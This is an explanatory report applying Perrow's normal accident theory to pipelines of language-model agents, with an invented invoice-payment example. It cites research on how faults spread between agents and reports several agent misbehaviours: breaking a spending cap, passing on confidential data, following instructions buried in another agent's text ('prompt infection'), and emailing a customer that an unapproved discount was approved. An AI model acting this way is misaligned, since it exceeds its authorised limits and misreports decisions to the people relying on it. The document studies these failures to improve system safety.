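# Normal accident theory and agent pipelines: tight coupling, interactive complexity and the spread of a single fault

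## What does normal accident theory say, and what is an agent pipeline?

Normal accident theory is an account, from the sociology of organisations, of why some technologies suffer serious accidents even when competent people run them carefully. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant and set it out in full in a 1984 book. He argued that some systems have parts that can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and leave people no time or slack to intervene. In such systems, he argued, small faults will eventually combine into a large accident. He applied the idea to aircraft, chemical plants, hospitals and banking as well as to reactors.

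An agent pipeline, a much newer kind of system, consists of several programs built on language models, which are trained on large bodies of text to produce text in response to text. Each program works on another's output, and some also act outside the pipeline, for instance by changing a database or sending money. An early mistake can pass from program to program before anybody notices it, so Perrow's theory might be relevant.

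### The accident at Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island had two loops of water. Water in the primary loop ran through the core under high pressure, picked up heat and carried it to the steam generators. There the heat boiled the water in the secondary loop, and the steam drove a turbine.

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed the secondary loop at Three Mile Island stopped. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* attributes this to an unspecified mechanical or electrical failure. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), suspected a faulty valve that had let water into the equipment for cleaning the secondary loop, but thought the trigger hardly mattered. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as they should. A reactor keeps giving off heat after shutdown, so emergency pumps started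 in order to keep water flowing to the steam generators. The water couldn't get through because someone had left two valves in the line closed after a routine test. A repair tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown this, according to Ohio University's *Book Review*, a teaching summary of Perrow's book, and eight minutes passed before anyone noticed the closed valves.

Pressure rose in the primary loop because nothing was carrying the heat away, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed again 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. TMIA's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* puts the loss in the first 100 minutes at about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of the reactor's coolant. A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed, but it registered only the signal sent to the valve, not the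 valve's actual position. The plant had added the light after an earlier failure of the same valve and, as Perrow noted, had done so cheaply.

No instrument measured the water over the core either, so the operators judged it by the level in the pressurizer, a tank that uses a cushion of steam to keep the primary loop at the right pressure. That level was rising while the core was losing water, because steam was forming where there should have been liquid. The operators had learned to fear a pressurizer full of water, which can no longer absorb shocks in the pipes, so they cut back the emergency water flowing into the loop. The core partly boiled dry and overheated, and more than half of it melted. Perrow (2001), in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, credited someone who arrived fresh about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core. The radioactive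 releases were small, and the NRC reports no detectable effects on health.

Perrow counted four failures, all within the first 13 seconds: the feedwater pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. Three of them had happened before, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. The plant had emergency pumps in case the main ones stopped, a backup valve behind the relief valve, and high-pressure injection in case coolant ran low. The combination of failures defeated these defences. The loss of cooling raised the pressure, which opened the relief valve. The light gave the operators no reason to close the backup valve, and the leak then produced steam that made the pressurizer reading misleading. Perrow called this "negative synergy", meaning harm far greater than the sum of what each failure would have done alone.

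The official inquiry, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, found that the operators' training was deficient and that their improper actions had aggravated what should have been a minor incident. Perrow replied that operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had cut back the emergency water in the same way in 1977, and that some of the reactor builder's own experts were still arguing over whether leaving it on was the greater danger. The operators had to decide before anyone could know that cutting back the water was wrong. After the accident the builder sent out new instructions, which proved dangerous at another plant within months and had to be changed again. This is a good defence of the cutback but a weaker defence of the two closed valves, which Perrow accepted as a simple mistake, though of a kind he thought no training would eliminate.

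### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow's 1981 article used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" almost as synonyms. *Normal accidents* (Perrow, 1999; first published in 1984) treats them as separate properties, and most of the theory's usefulness comes from that separation.

Interactive complexity is about how the parts of a system affect one another. Perrow called an interaction linear if it is part of the expected production sequence, or if it falls outside that sequence but anyone can see it. For example, when a crane's cable snaps above a boiler, nobody planned for the load to hit the boiler, but the operator knows at once what is about to happen. Complex interactions are unplanned, or planned but so rarely used that people have forgotten them, and operators cannot see or understand them in time.

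One of Perrow's examples is the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, which grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The gash was where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat and crept along a shaft into the engine room, which was close to the cargo but not connected to it by design. There the oil evaporated and exploded. The crew turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil.

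"Linear" here means expected and visible. It does not mean that the parts stand in a chain. Perrow classed the production of fighter aircraft as linear, although it is anything but simple, because people know in advance how its steps bear on one another. A chemical plant may look like a row of stages and still have complex interactions, since engineers often take waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, and a disturbance can then travel backwards. The difference is also one of degree. Even in the most complex system the great majority of interactions are linear. The encyclopedia entry lists the features that shift the balance:

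| Complex interactions are more likely where | Linear interactions are more likely where |
|---|---|
| parts stand close together | parts stand well apart |
| one component serves several others, so that its loss disables them all (a common-mode failure) | each connection serves a single purpose |
| subsystems depend on one another | subsystems are separate |
| few substitutes exist | substitutes are easy to find |
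| feedback loops are common | feedback loops are few |
| controls have several functions and affect each other | each control has one function |
| operators infer the state of the system from indirect signs | operators observe the state directly |
| people understand the process only partly | people understand the process well |

Coupling concerns what happens after one part has affected another. Two things are tightly coupled when there is "no slack or buffer or give" between them, according to a line from the book quoted in HiddenCove's blog essay *When Accidents Are Normal*. Perrow gave several criteria for tight coupling. One is that the process cannot wait until somebody attends to it. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, whereas operators had 15 and 30 minutes in two designs from other firms. A tightly coupled process also has a fixed order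 of steps and only one method of reaching the goal, while a loosely coupled one offers several methods. Finally, it has little slack, or spare capacity that can be wasted without much harm, in supplies, equipment and staff.

The remaining criterion concerns recovery. A tightly coupled system has only the buffers and substitutes that its designers planned, whereas people can often improvise them in a loosely coupled one. Some improvisation is possible even in a reactor. At Three Mile Island, the staff kept coolant moving with two pumps that were not designed for the job, one of which soon failed while the other ran for days. Perrow argued that such luck is rare when the process cannot be paused.

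Loose coupling also has drawbacks. Disturbances travel slowly through a loosely coupled system, but so do warnings. After the 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, an engineer at the reactor's builder wrote a memo urging the company to warn every plant with the same equipment. The memo passed between departments for nineteen months, and the company sent it out only after the Three Mile Island accident. Each plant was tightly coupled internally but only loosely coupled to the others. Perrow also observed that designers of loosely coupled systems tend to rely on accidental safety margins and leave out quite obvious safeguards.

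Perrow plotted the two properties on a grid, with interactions running from linear on the left to complex on the right, and coupling from loose at the bottom to tight at the top.

- **Top left, linear and tight: a dam.** Everyone understands what a breach will do, but nobody can isolate it from the rest of the structure.
- **Bottom left, linear and loose: most manufacturing.** When a machine breaks down, its effects are plain and the factory can usually work around it.
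- **Bottom right, complex and loose: a university.** Its parts affect one another in surprising ways, yet it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or take back a mistaken decision.
- **Top right, complex and tight: a nuclear plant.** Surprises occur there and spread before anyone has worked out what they are.

Systems in the top right corner also need contradictory kinds of management. Tight coupling requires central control, because responses must be immediate and only those at the top can see the whole system. Complexity requires decentralized control, because the people closest to an odd reading have the best chance of making sense of it. Perrow saw no clear way to resolve this conflict without costly redesign. A system's place in the grid can change, however. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled once separation rules and narrow lanes were technically feasible.

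### What "normal" means

Perrow called the term "normal accident" odd. He wrote in the book that it expresses "an integral characteristic of the system, not a statement of frequency", and gave the example that dying is normal although each of us does it only once. His description of how rare these accidents are changed. The 1981 article has "infrequent, but far from rare" and forecasts about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years, while the book has "uncommon, even rare". In both, he claimed that a system that is complex and tightly coupled will have such an accident given enough time, however hard people try to prevent it. According to the theory, the risk grows with the system's complexity, including any complexity added by safety features. The theory has critics, and *Beyond Normal Accidents* offers an alternative meant to avoid its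 limitations.

Perrow also calls a normal accident a "system accident." It happens when several failures interact in a way the designers did not anticipate. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow an anticipated path. The distinction does not depend on how many parts fail. A collapsing dam breaks in many places but is still a component failure accident, and Perrow wrote in 1981 that a system accident may have a single origin if it leads to events nobody expected.

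Component failure accidents are far more common than normal accidents, and Perrow put most famous disasters among them, including Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez*. He attributed these to large, avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) added Fukushima, whose operator had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, and described a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe. Three Mile Island itself fits that description badly, because Perrow had written in 2001 that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard.

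It is easier to test whether anyone anticipated the interaction than how hard people tried, but that test also needs to be applied carefully. An engineer at another utility had described much of the Three Mile Island sequence in a report that reached the NRC in November 1977, but the people in the control room knew nothing about it. The test can classify accidents only if "anticipated" means that the design, procedures or training took account of the interaction, not just that someone had once thought of it.

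Component failure accidents and system accidents call for different remedies. After a component failure accident, it makes sense to replace the part, retrain the staff or punish the negligent manager. If Perrow is right about system accidents, those measures leave the cause in place, and the remaining options are to make the interactions more linear and the coupling looser, run the system on a smaller scale, or abandon it.

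### Agents and pipelines

A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that an ordinary program runs in a loop so that it can use tools. At each turn, the model receives the task and a record of what has happened so far, then writes a tool call, which is a request for the next action in a fixed format. The program carries out the action and adds the result to the record. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program stops it. A tool can be a search engine, a database, a program that runs code or a payment service. Some tools only fetch information, but a wrong call to a tool that changes something has effects that outlast the conversation.

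A trajectory is the full record of one run, including its messages, tool calls, results and final output. Anyone investigating where a run went wrong starts with the trajectory.

An agent pipeline connects several agents and tools so that the output of one becomes the input of another. An orchestrator hands out the subtasks and collects the results. It may be a plain program that calls the same agents in the same order every time, or an agent that decides as it goes which agent to call next. Agents can also work side by side, send work back for correction or write to a shared database, so a pipeline need not be a straight line. Even a straight-line pipeline is not necessarily linear in Perrow's sense, which depends on whether people expect and can see how its parts affect one another.

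This report uses an invented example, the invoice pipeline, throughout. Five agents process a company's incoming invoices. The first reads the scanned invoice and extracts the supplier's name, the amount, the order number and the bank account. The second finds the order in the company's records and matches the invoice to it. The third updates the supplier record, for instance when an invoice carries a new address or account number. The fourth pays the invoice by calling the bank's payment service, and the fifth writes a report for the accounts department. A simple program, the orchestrator, passes results between the agents. The third and fourth agents change things outside the pipeline. The company can correct a supplier record if it notices the mistake, but after a payment it can only ask for the money back.

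Tracing a mistake through such a pipeline requires distinguishing between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause, an error is the wrong state it produces, and a failure is the point at which the system does not deliver what it should. Suppose the first agent misreads a smudged 7 in the account number as a 1. The misreading is the fault. The wrong number in the supplier record is the error, which may do no harm for months if the company buys nothing more from that supplier. The failure comes when the fourth agent sends money to the wrong account.

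Perrow used "failure" more loosely, for any part that did not work. In the stricter vocabulary, his stuck relief valve is a fault, the falling water level in the core is an error, and the melted fuel is a failure. The labels also depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. If the first agent hands over a wrong account number, that is a failure to someone testing that agent alone, but a fault to someone running the whole pipeline, where the number must still pass through four more agents.

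## Are agent pipelines complex and tightly coupled in Perrow's sense?

Several authors applied normal accident theory to AI before anyone ran pipelines of language-model agents, and most of them wrote about AI systems in general. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that applying Perrow to a particular deployment requires an account of how its parts interact. For the invoice pipeline, that means following one wrong number through it and checking Perrow's criteria along the way.

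### Early applications of the theory to AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, argued that AI systems meet all the criteria for normal accidents. Machine-learning models are opaque, so operators must infer what a model is doing from its behaviour, and no test can cover every situation it will encounter. Many are also fast. A high-frequency trading program, for example, can act before anybody could stop it, and Maas thought such systems were arguably more tightly coupled than nuclear reactors. He also warned that automatic safety devices add parts that can themselves fail unnoticed.

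Maas allowed an exception for the algorithms that courts were already using to inform sentencing. A biased algorithm does real harm there, but a human organisation has to act on each recommendation and usually has time to look for errors first. On this view, coupling depends less on the algorithm than on what happens between its decision and the effect.

In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) used the theory to score the risk of a system accident, from low for loosely coupled, linear systems to catastrophic for tightly coupled, complex ones. They also listed four factors that determine whether people can intervene in time: how long an output takes to have its effect, how much of the system's state people can observe, how often they look, and whether they can correct a fault once they find it.

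Williams and Yampolskiy scored each system separately for each thing it affects. They rated a robot vacuum cleaner medium risk for its movements around the house and low risk for the cleanliness of the floor. The invoice pipeline would likewise get a higher risk score for payments than for changes to the supplier record. They conceded that complexity is partly subjective, because an interaction that confuses a novice may be routine to an experienced operator.

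Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, considered the AI of the time complex but not tightly coupled, because "few systems pipe models together", though they expected that to change. They also proposed adding two properties to Perrow's pair: availability, because almost anyone can obtain a model, and incompleteness, because models work only up to a certain level of accuracy. One of their observations favours pipelines. Early machine translation used several separate steps, and checks between them could stop an error from spreading, whereas a single large network that does the whole job has no such checkpoints.

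None of these authors examined agents that pass work to one another in ordinary language and act on the result. Their arguments about opacity and speed also apply to such agents, but claims about the hand-offs need separate evidence, most of which dates from 2025 and 2026.

### One wrong number, five agents

In the earlier example, the first agent misreads a smudged 7 in the account number as a 1. The second agent compares the supplier's name, the amount and the order number with the company's records. All three are right, and the order does not include a bank account, so the match succeeds. The third agent finds that the account number differs from the one on file. Suppliers sometimes change banks, and updating the record is this agent's job, so it overwrites the old number.

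Before paying, the fourth agent compares the invoice data with the supplier record. The two match because the third agent has just copied one into the other, so the fourth agent sends the money to the wrong account. The fifth agent reports that the pipeline matched and paid the invoice.

The number mostly follows the route that the designers planned. If it did so throughout, the result would be a component failure accident. Between the third and fourth agents, however, the update destroys the evidence that the check relies on, even though both work as intended. This is a small example of what Perrow meant by a complex interaction.

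A careful designer could also find this interaction on paper, after which it would no longer be unanticipated. An ordinary program might even have stopped the fault at the first hand-off, because international account numbers (IBANs) contain check digits that expose any single misread digit. Whether the invoice pipeline is complex therefore depends on how many such interactions it has and whether people can find them before they do damage. Containing language models does not by itself make it complex.

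### Interactive complexity

Perrow's first sign of complexity is that parts are close together. In a pipeline, closeness mostly means shared access to resources. Two agents that never exchange a message are still close if they write to the same database or spend from the same budget.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested this in simulated companies. In one simulation, five customer-service agents dealt in turn with the same customer. Each could pay compensation up to its own limit, and a company-wide cap applied to the total. The agents broke the cap in 47 of 60 runs, although they could make every payment within their own limits. All ten models tested broke it at least once. The agents could look up earlier payments, but did so less often when the researchers put them under more pressure to perform.

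The researchers designed the simulation to allow this failure, so 78% is not an estimate for real companies. After they changed the controls in the workflow, the cap held in all 20 new runs, which used a single model. Some of the complexity in a pipeline may therefore be easy to remove once somebody has found it.

Another of Perrow's signs is controls that have several functions. An agent's main control is its prompt, the written instructions it follows, and it is hard to change one behaviour through the prompt without affecting others. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, note that small changes in phrasing can alter an agent's performance dramatically. Agents also receive data and instructions through the same channel. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, describe "prompt infection",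 in which an agent treats text from another agent as authoritative and follows an instruction buried in it. Their paper is a taxonomy and does not measure how often this happens.

Perrow also asked whether operators see the state of the system directly. Pipelines have an advantage over Three Mile Island in this respect, because investigators can read the full record of a run. When Ma and colleagues gave an auditing agent the records of 100 runs, it identified all 44 in which they had planted a failure. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56, though those runs could contain genuine faults that nobody had planted.

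However, the audit took place after the runs had finished, and a complete record can still contain a false statement that looks ordinary. A wrong account number has the same format as a right one, and the final report reads equally well with either. The model's reasoning is harder to inspect. An agent may write out its reasons before acting, but *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists actions that contradict the stated reasoning among the common failures of communication between agents.

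Feedback loops make this worse, because an error can return to a stage that got things right the first time. Ma and colleagues simulated a sales team whose agents summarised a meeting, updated the customer database, prepared a forecast and wrote to the customer, then repeated the cycle. In one run, a finance manager said he was personally inclined to support an 18% discount, but the pricing committee had not approved it. A later summary left out that limitation, the database listed the request as reviewed, and an agent emailed the customer that the discount was approved.

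Across the whole experiment, the first summary misstated the status of the decision in only 3 of 146 cases. The database entry that followed misstated it in 43 of 150. The second-round summary misstated it in 38 of 96, most likely because it drew on the faulty entry. The invoice pipeline would have a similar loop if the first agent could check the supplier record when a digit was smudged. The wrong number on file would then make the same misreading more likely next month.

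### One model behind several agents

Maas used Perrow's term "common-mode failure" loosely, for cases where nobody can tell where an error came from. Agent pipelines can have common-mode failures in the strict sense, because several agents may depend on the same model. If all five agents use one model from one provider, an outage stops all of them. An outage is obvious, but a mistake that every agent makes while the model keeps running is harder to notice.

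In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often two agents fail together across 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. An ordinary program scored the results. With two copies of the same small model, both agents failed in 90.0% of the tasks in which at least one did. Using a different model for the second agent weakened the link between their failures, but choosing one from another vendor brought no significant further improvement.

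The 90% figure comes from one small model and may not hold for larger ones, but other work also finds shared mistakes, even between different models. Reid and colleagues' 2026 report cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar result in programming. Knight and Leveson had found that programs written independently by people often failed on the same inputs. When other researchers repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents using 23 models, they also found substantial common-mode failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that errors become more correlated as models become more capable, so better models may make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain.

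Adding agents doesn't necessarily dilute shared errors. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) analyses agents in financial markets, where each agent's actions change the conditions the others face. It shows mathematically that the agents' correlated errors do not average out as their number grows.

Sharing a model matters only where two agents answer the same question. In the invoice pipeline, only the first agent sees the scan. The other four would inherit its misreading whichever models they used. A shared model would become a problem if the company added a sixth agent to read the scan again.

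The problem does arise in the pipeline described in *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), where 21 agents construct investment portfolios and another acts as chief investment officer. The paper warns that if all the agents share a model, their apparent variety could amount to "a single hidden bet". The portfolio agents call conventional optimisation programs whose calculations do not depend on the language model, so the paper places the risk mainly in the agents' judgements of one another's work.

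### Tight coupling and the flexibility of agents

The invoice pipeline meets most of Perrow's criteria for tight coupling. The orchestrator passes each result on as soon as it arrives, the steps have a fixed order, and nobody at the company can cancel a completed payment. The agents may also work faster than people can review their work, which Reid and colleagues list as a risk factor in their 2026 report.

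Their 2025 report gives an invented example much like the invoice pipeline. An agent that forecasts demand misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A second agent orders materials for 105,000 units, a third reorganises the factory, and a fourth books trucks and warehouses. Each does what its designers expected, given the number it received, so this is tight coupling without much complexity. A simple limit on order size would have stopped the error. The report attributes the spread to agents' tendency to accept flawed input that a human colleague might have questioned.

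Experiments offer some support for this. In another of Ma and colleagues' simulations, one agent relayed a user's questions to a specialist agent with access to confidential records. The researchers found 73 cases in which the specialist disclosed something it should have withheld, and the relay passed the information on in 70 of them. Reid and colleagues also cite an experiment by Barrak with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

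However, agents are loosely coupled in a way that a chemical plant is not. A plant cannot route its product around a broken stage unless somebody has built a bypass. An agent whose search tool fails can try another tool or change its plan. Agents can also interpret a date in an unfamiliar format or ask for a missing detail. Designers do not have to provide each of these alternatives in advance, and Perrow regarded room for improvisation as a mark of loose coupling.

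Many faults stop before they reach the end of the pipeline. In the discount simulation, the workflow caught 60 of 96 hand-off errors before they reached the customer. In a simulation of contract reviews, the agents sent the contract to the wrong reviewer in 149 of 240 runs, but the full chain of failures continued through final approval in only 6.

Many deployed systems are also simpler than the experiments. For their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues consulted people in marketplaces, insurance, finance and AI start-ups. They found that companies rarely connected agents by design, apart from coding tools that start several worker agents at once. Customer-facing systems usually passed a case from one agent to the next with all the original information, and often only one agent was active at a time. The consultation covered a selection of organisations in mid-2026, and the report describes the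 market as moving rapidly.

The ability to ask a question helps only if the agent uses it. The specialist agent in the confidentiality simulation had a channel for checking what the user was allowed to see, but did not use it for that purpose in any of the 90 runs.

Reid and colleagues invent an example of what might prompt an agent to ask for missing information. An employee wants to fly to a conference, and a chatbot passes the request to a booking agent as plain text, without a departure airport or class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the chatbot fills in a form instead, the empty fields prompt the booking agent to stop and ask. A conventional program would probably have rejected the incomplete request, which is inconvenient but keeps the fault from spreading. An agent that tolerates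 malformed input can remove that accidental buffer.

A form can show that information is missing, but a completed field may still be false. In the discount simulation, the first error in the decision's status most often appeared in a database field.

Flexibility also makes a pipeline more complex, because an agent that finds its own way around a broken step creates a sequence that nobody planned. Suppose the bank's payment service fails to respond and the fourth agent sends the payment by another route. That is useful if the first payment failed, but if only the confirmation was lost, the company pays twice. On Perrow's grid, this improvisation moves the pipeline down towards loose coupling and right towards complexity.

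### Coupling in time and coupling in meaning

Perrow's criteria for coupling mostly concern time and resources. AHRQ PSNet, a US health agency's patient-safety website, summarises tight coupling as time-dependence. By that standard, the company could loosen the invoice pipeline's coupling just by making payments once a week. The wrong account number would then sit in the supplier record for several days, during which anyone could correct it.

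But the delay gives nobody a reason to check the number. On Friday, the fourth agent reads it and pays the wrong account, just as it would have on Monday. The agents are loosely coupled in time but tightly coupled in meaning, because the fourth agent gets its information about the account from the third and has no independent evidence. Perrow did not draw this distinction. His general description of tight coupling, in which what happens in one part directly affects another, covers both kinds, but his criteria mostly detect coupling in time.

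The difference matters because a physical disturbance can get worse by itself. At Three Mile Island, the core lost water every minute that the valve stayed open. A false belief, such as a wrong number, stays the same until someone corrects it, but other agents or employees may copy it in the meantime. Bisconti and colleagues argue that language models amplify errors through interpretation rather than physical coupling. Reid and colleagues warn in their 2026 report that a fabrication can enter a shared record, and that other agents and people may then rely on it as fact.

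A false belief can arise even when every message is true. In another invented example from the 2025 report, an agent managing a power grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents to use power normally. Demand surges and the substation fails again. Waiting an hour before publishing might have given the engineers time to finish the repair, but it would not have corrected the misunderstanding. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a wider version of the problem, in which cooperating agents interpret a shared objective inconsistently.

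The two kinds of coupling need different remedies. More time helps when people would notice the problem if they could keep up. Loosening the coupling in meaning requires evidence from outside the chain. An employee could phone the supplier on a number the company already had, or the third agent could keep the old account number on file until someone confirms the new one. A pipeline with such a check could pay promptly and still be safer than one that waits a week with no check.

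This also limits Maas's exception for slow institutions. A court or an accounts department can stop an error only if somebody checks the output against other evidence. Maas himself noted that human operators may approve a system's incorrect requests from habit.

### Where different pipelines belong on the grid

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues rank arrangements of agents by exposure to failure, from a single agent, which has the least, to an orchestrator with specialised helpers, and then to groups of agents without central control. The ranking helps in judging complexity but leaves out what the agents can do to the outside world. A loosely organised group that discusses research ideas can take all week, while a simple sequence of agents may spend money within minutes. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that AI systems with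 few connections to other systems probably pose less severe risks.

Agent pipelines therefore fall in more than one part of Perrow's grid. Health care does too. According to AHRQ PSNet, many health organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled. The most worrying pipelines have several agents adjusting the same live system. The Australian telecommunications company Telstra, for instance, has run a trial in which agents detect network outages and move critical applications to working hardware. The table classifies four kinds of pipeline by their interactions and their coupling in time. Coupling in meaning can be tight in any of them unless someone has arranged an independent check.

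| Kind of pipeline | Interactions | Coupling in time | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents turn letters into draft database entries, and staff compare each draft with the original | Mostly linear | Loose | The steps are known in advance, and a draft has no effect until someone accepts it. |
| The invoice pipeline, with a fixed order of steps and immediate payment | Mostly linear | Tight | The route is known, but payment follows within minutes and the company cannot cancel it. The shared supplier record adds some complexity. |
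| An orchestrator agent assigns research or coding tasks as it goes, and all work stays in a separate copy until a person reviews it | Complex | Loose | Nobody knows beforehand which agents will rely on which results, but people can stop the work, repeat it or discard it. |
| Several agents repair a live network, each reacting to changes that the others make | Complex | Tight | The agents affect one another through the network, and a bad combination of changes can disrupt service before anyone understands it. |

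## How can the spread of one fault be measured and predicted?

Perrow's grid shows what kind of trouble to expect from a pipeline, but not how far a particular fault will spread. To measure that, researchers insert a fault into a pipeline and compare the result with a run without it. They also build mathematical models to predict the spread, because nobody can test every fault in every place.

### Running the same task twice

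Engineers have long tested computer hardware and networked software by fault injection, which means putting a known fault into a running system to see how the system responds. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, applied the method to messages between agents. Their program intercepts a message before the receiving agent reads it, and can drop it, delay it, remove part of it, change its meaning or replace it with an old one. In a matching run without faults, messages pass through the same program unchanged, so the program itself cannot account for a difference between the runs. The researchers also checked whether each fault reached its target, and excluded from the analysis the 318 of 16,200 planned faults that did not.

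To test the invoice pipeline this way, an engineer would process the same invoice twice, changing the 7 to a 1 in the first agent's output on the second run. The engineer would then compare every later message, the supplier record, the payment and the final report between the two runs.

Comparing one faulty run with one clean run is rarely enough, because language models choose their words partly at random, so two clean runs can also differ. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an experiment that allowed for this by repeating each of 218 tasks. The researchers ran each task 8 to 13 times on an intact language model and 15 to 25 times with one of the model's stored numbers corrupted.

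In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026), researchers delayed a single call to the language model by one second. In a minimal pipeline with a planner and a coder, the whole run slowed by about the length of the delay. In ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together, the slowdown averaged 48 times the delay. The median was only 13.9 times, so a few very slow runs account for much of the average. Some of those runs may have been slow simply because the agents happened to exchange more messages.

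### Reach, content and success

Comparing two runs can yield three measurements. Reach is the number of later steps, agents or outside systems that the fault affects. Change in content is how much the messages differ between the runs. Loss of task success is how much less often the pipeline completes its task.

The misread account number is wrong by one digit, so the change in content is tiny. Its reach is five, because it affects the third agent, the supplier record, the fourth agent, the bank and the fifth agent's report. The loss of success is total because the supplier gets no money. If the account number had been read correctly and the fifth agent had only worded its report differently, the change in content would have been large but the loss of success would have been zero.

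Measuring how far a fault spreads requires a rule for when it has affected an agent. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output implies the claim or depends on it. Quoting the claim to reject it does not count. They measure spread by the share of agents that have adopted the claim. They planted an outdated notice about a data source in six widely used frameworks for building groups of agents, and in five of them every agent eventually adopted it. However, they put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which an agent has good reason to trust, so an ordinary mistake might not spread as far.

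One measure of error can improve while another gets worse, so tracking only one can give the false impression that errors are disappearing. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) had up to three agents revise an answer in turn and scored each version for unsupported or false claims. In the three-agent chains, the average score for such claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

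Zhou and colleagues recorded each fault's effects on later work separately from the final result. Of the 15,882 faults that arrived, 89.4% traceably affected what later agents did, and 80.2% of the runs ended in failure. In 1,457 runs, the pipeline completed its task despite such an effect. The failure rate partly reflects a strict definition, under which a correct answer could still count as a failure if its supporting evidence had been lost along the way.

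They also counted silent failures, in which the pipeline carried on without any sign of trouble and then failed. These made up 20.7% of the failures with complete records. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing and zero when the final hand-over of evidence never arrived. The next agent stops when a message is missing but can carry on with an incomplete one because it still looks like a message.

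### The chain

The simplest model treats a run as a chain of steps that must all be correct. If each step is correct with probability p, independently of the others, then all N steps are correct with probability pᴺ. With 99% reliability per step, all 50 steps of a 50-step run are correct about 60% of the time, and the probability falls below half at 69 steps.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that agents might follow a similar rule, with a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. Doubling the length of a task would then square the probability of success. Ord abandoned the idea in 2026, after further analyses suggested that the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of success against task length cannot establish this decline either. If some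 tasks are easier than others, most successes on long tasks will be on easy ones, and the risk will seem to decline even if it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same tasks are more informative, and in Zhao's analysis of them no model clearly showed a declining risk.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the chain formula on 19 language models. The models had to call online services, first in single subtasks and then in chains of up to 20. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks, so the formula gives a pass rate of about 35% for a chain of 20, but the actual rate was 72.7%. Across all 19 models, on chains that at least some of them could pass, the formula gave 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%.

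Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the grading of a chain did not recheck every intermediate step, so some errors did not affect the result. Second, a model that succeeds on the early parts of a simulated service usually succeeds on the later parts too. As an extreme example, suppose that each of 50 steps fails 1% of the time, but all the failures occur in the same 1% of runs. Then 99% of runs are free of errors, compared with about 60% if the failures were independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that correlated errors make success fall faster than independent errors would, but its derivation does not hold in this example.

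The formula's other weakness is that it treats the first error as the end of the run, when later steps can improve or worsen the outcome. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that in recorded software-engineering runs, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. Hard tasks may explain part of that difference, since they produce more errors throughout.

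Errors can also be repaired. In one of Zhou and colleagues' comparisons, a message with data from a website failed to arrive in 110 runs. The agents later obtained data again in 82 of those runs, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds recovery to the chain by giving a run three possible states: clean, contaminated and irreversibly failed. In its example, each step in a clean run has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step in a contaminated run has a 5% chance of turning the error into a permanent failure. If agents never correct anything, about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure over 100 steps. If each step in a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of removing the error, about 60% do, even though the error rate is the same. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the error rate alone cannot predict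 how a long run will end.

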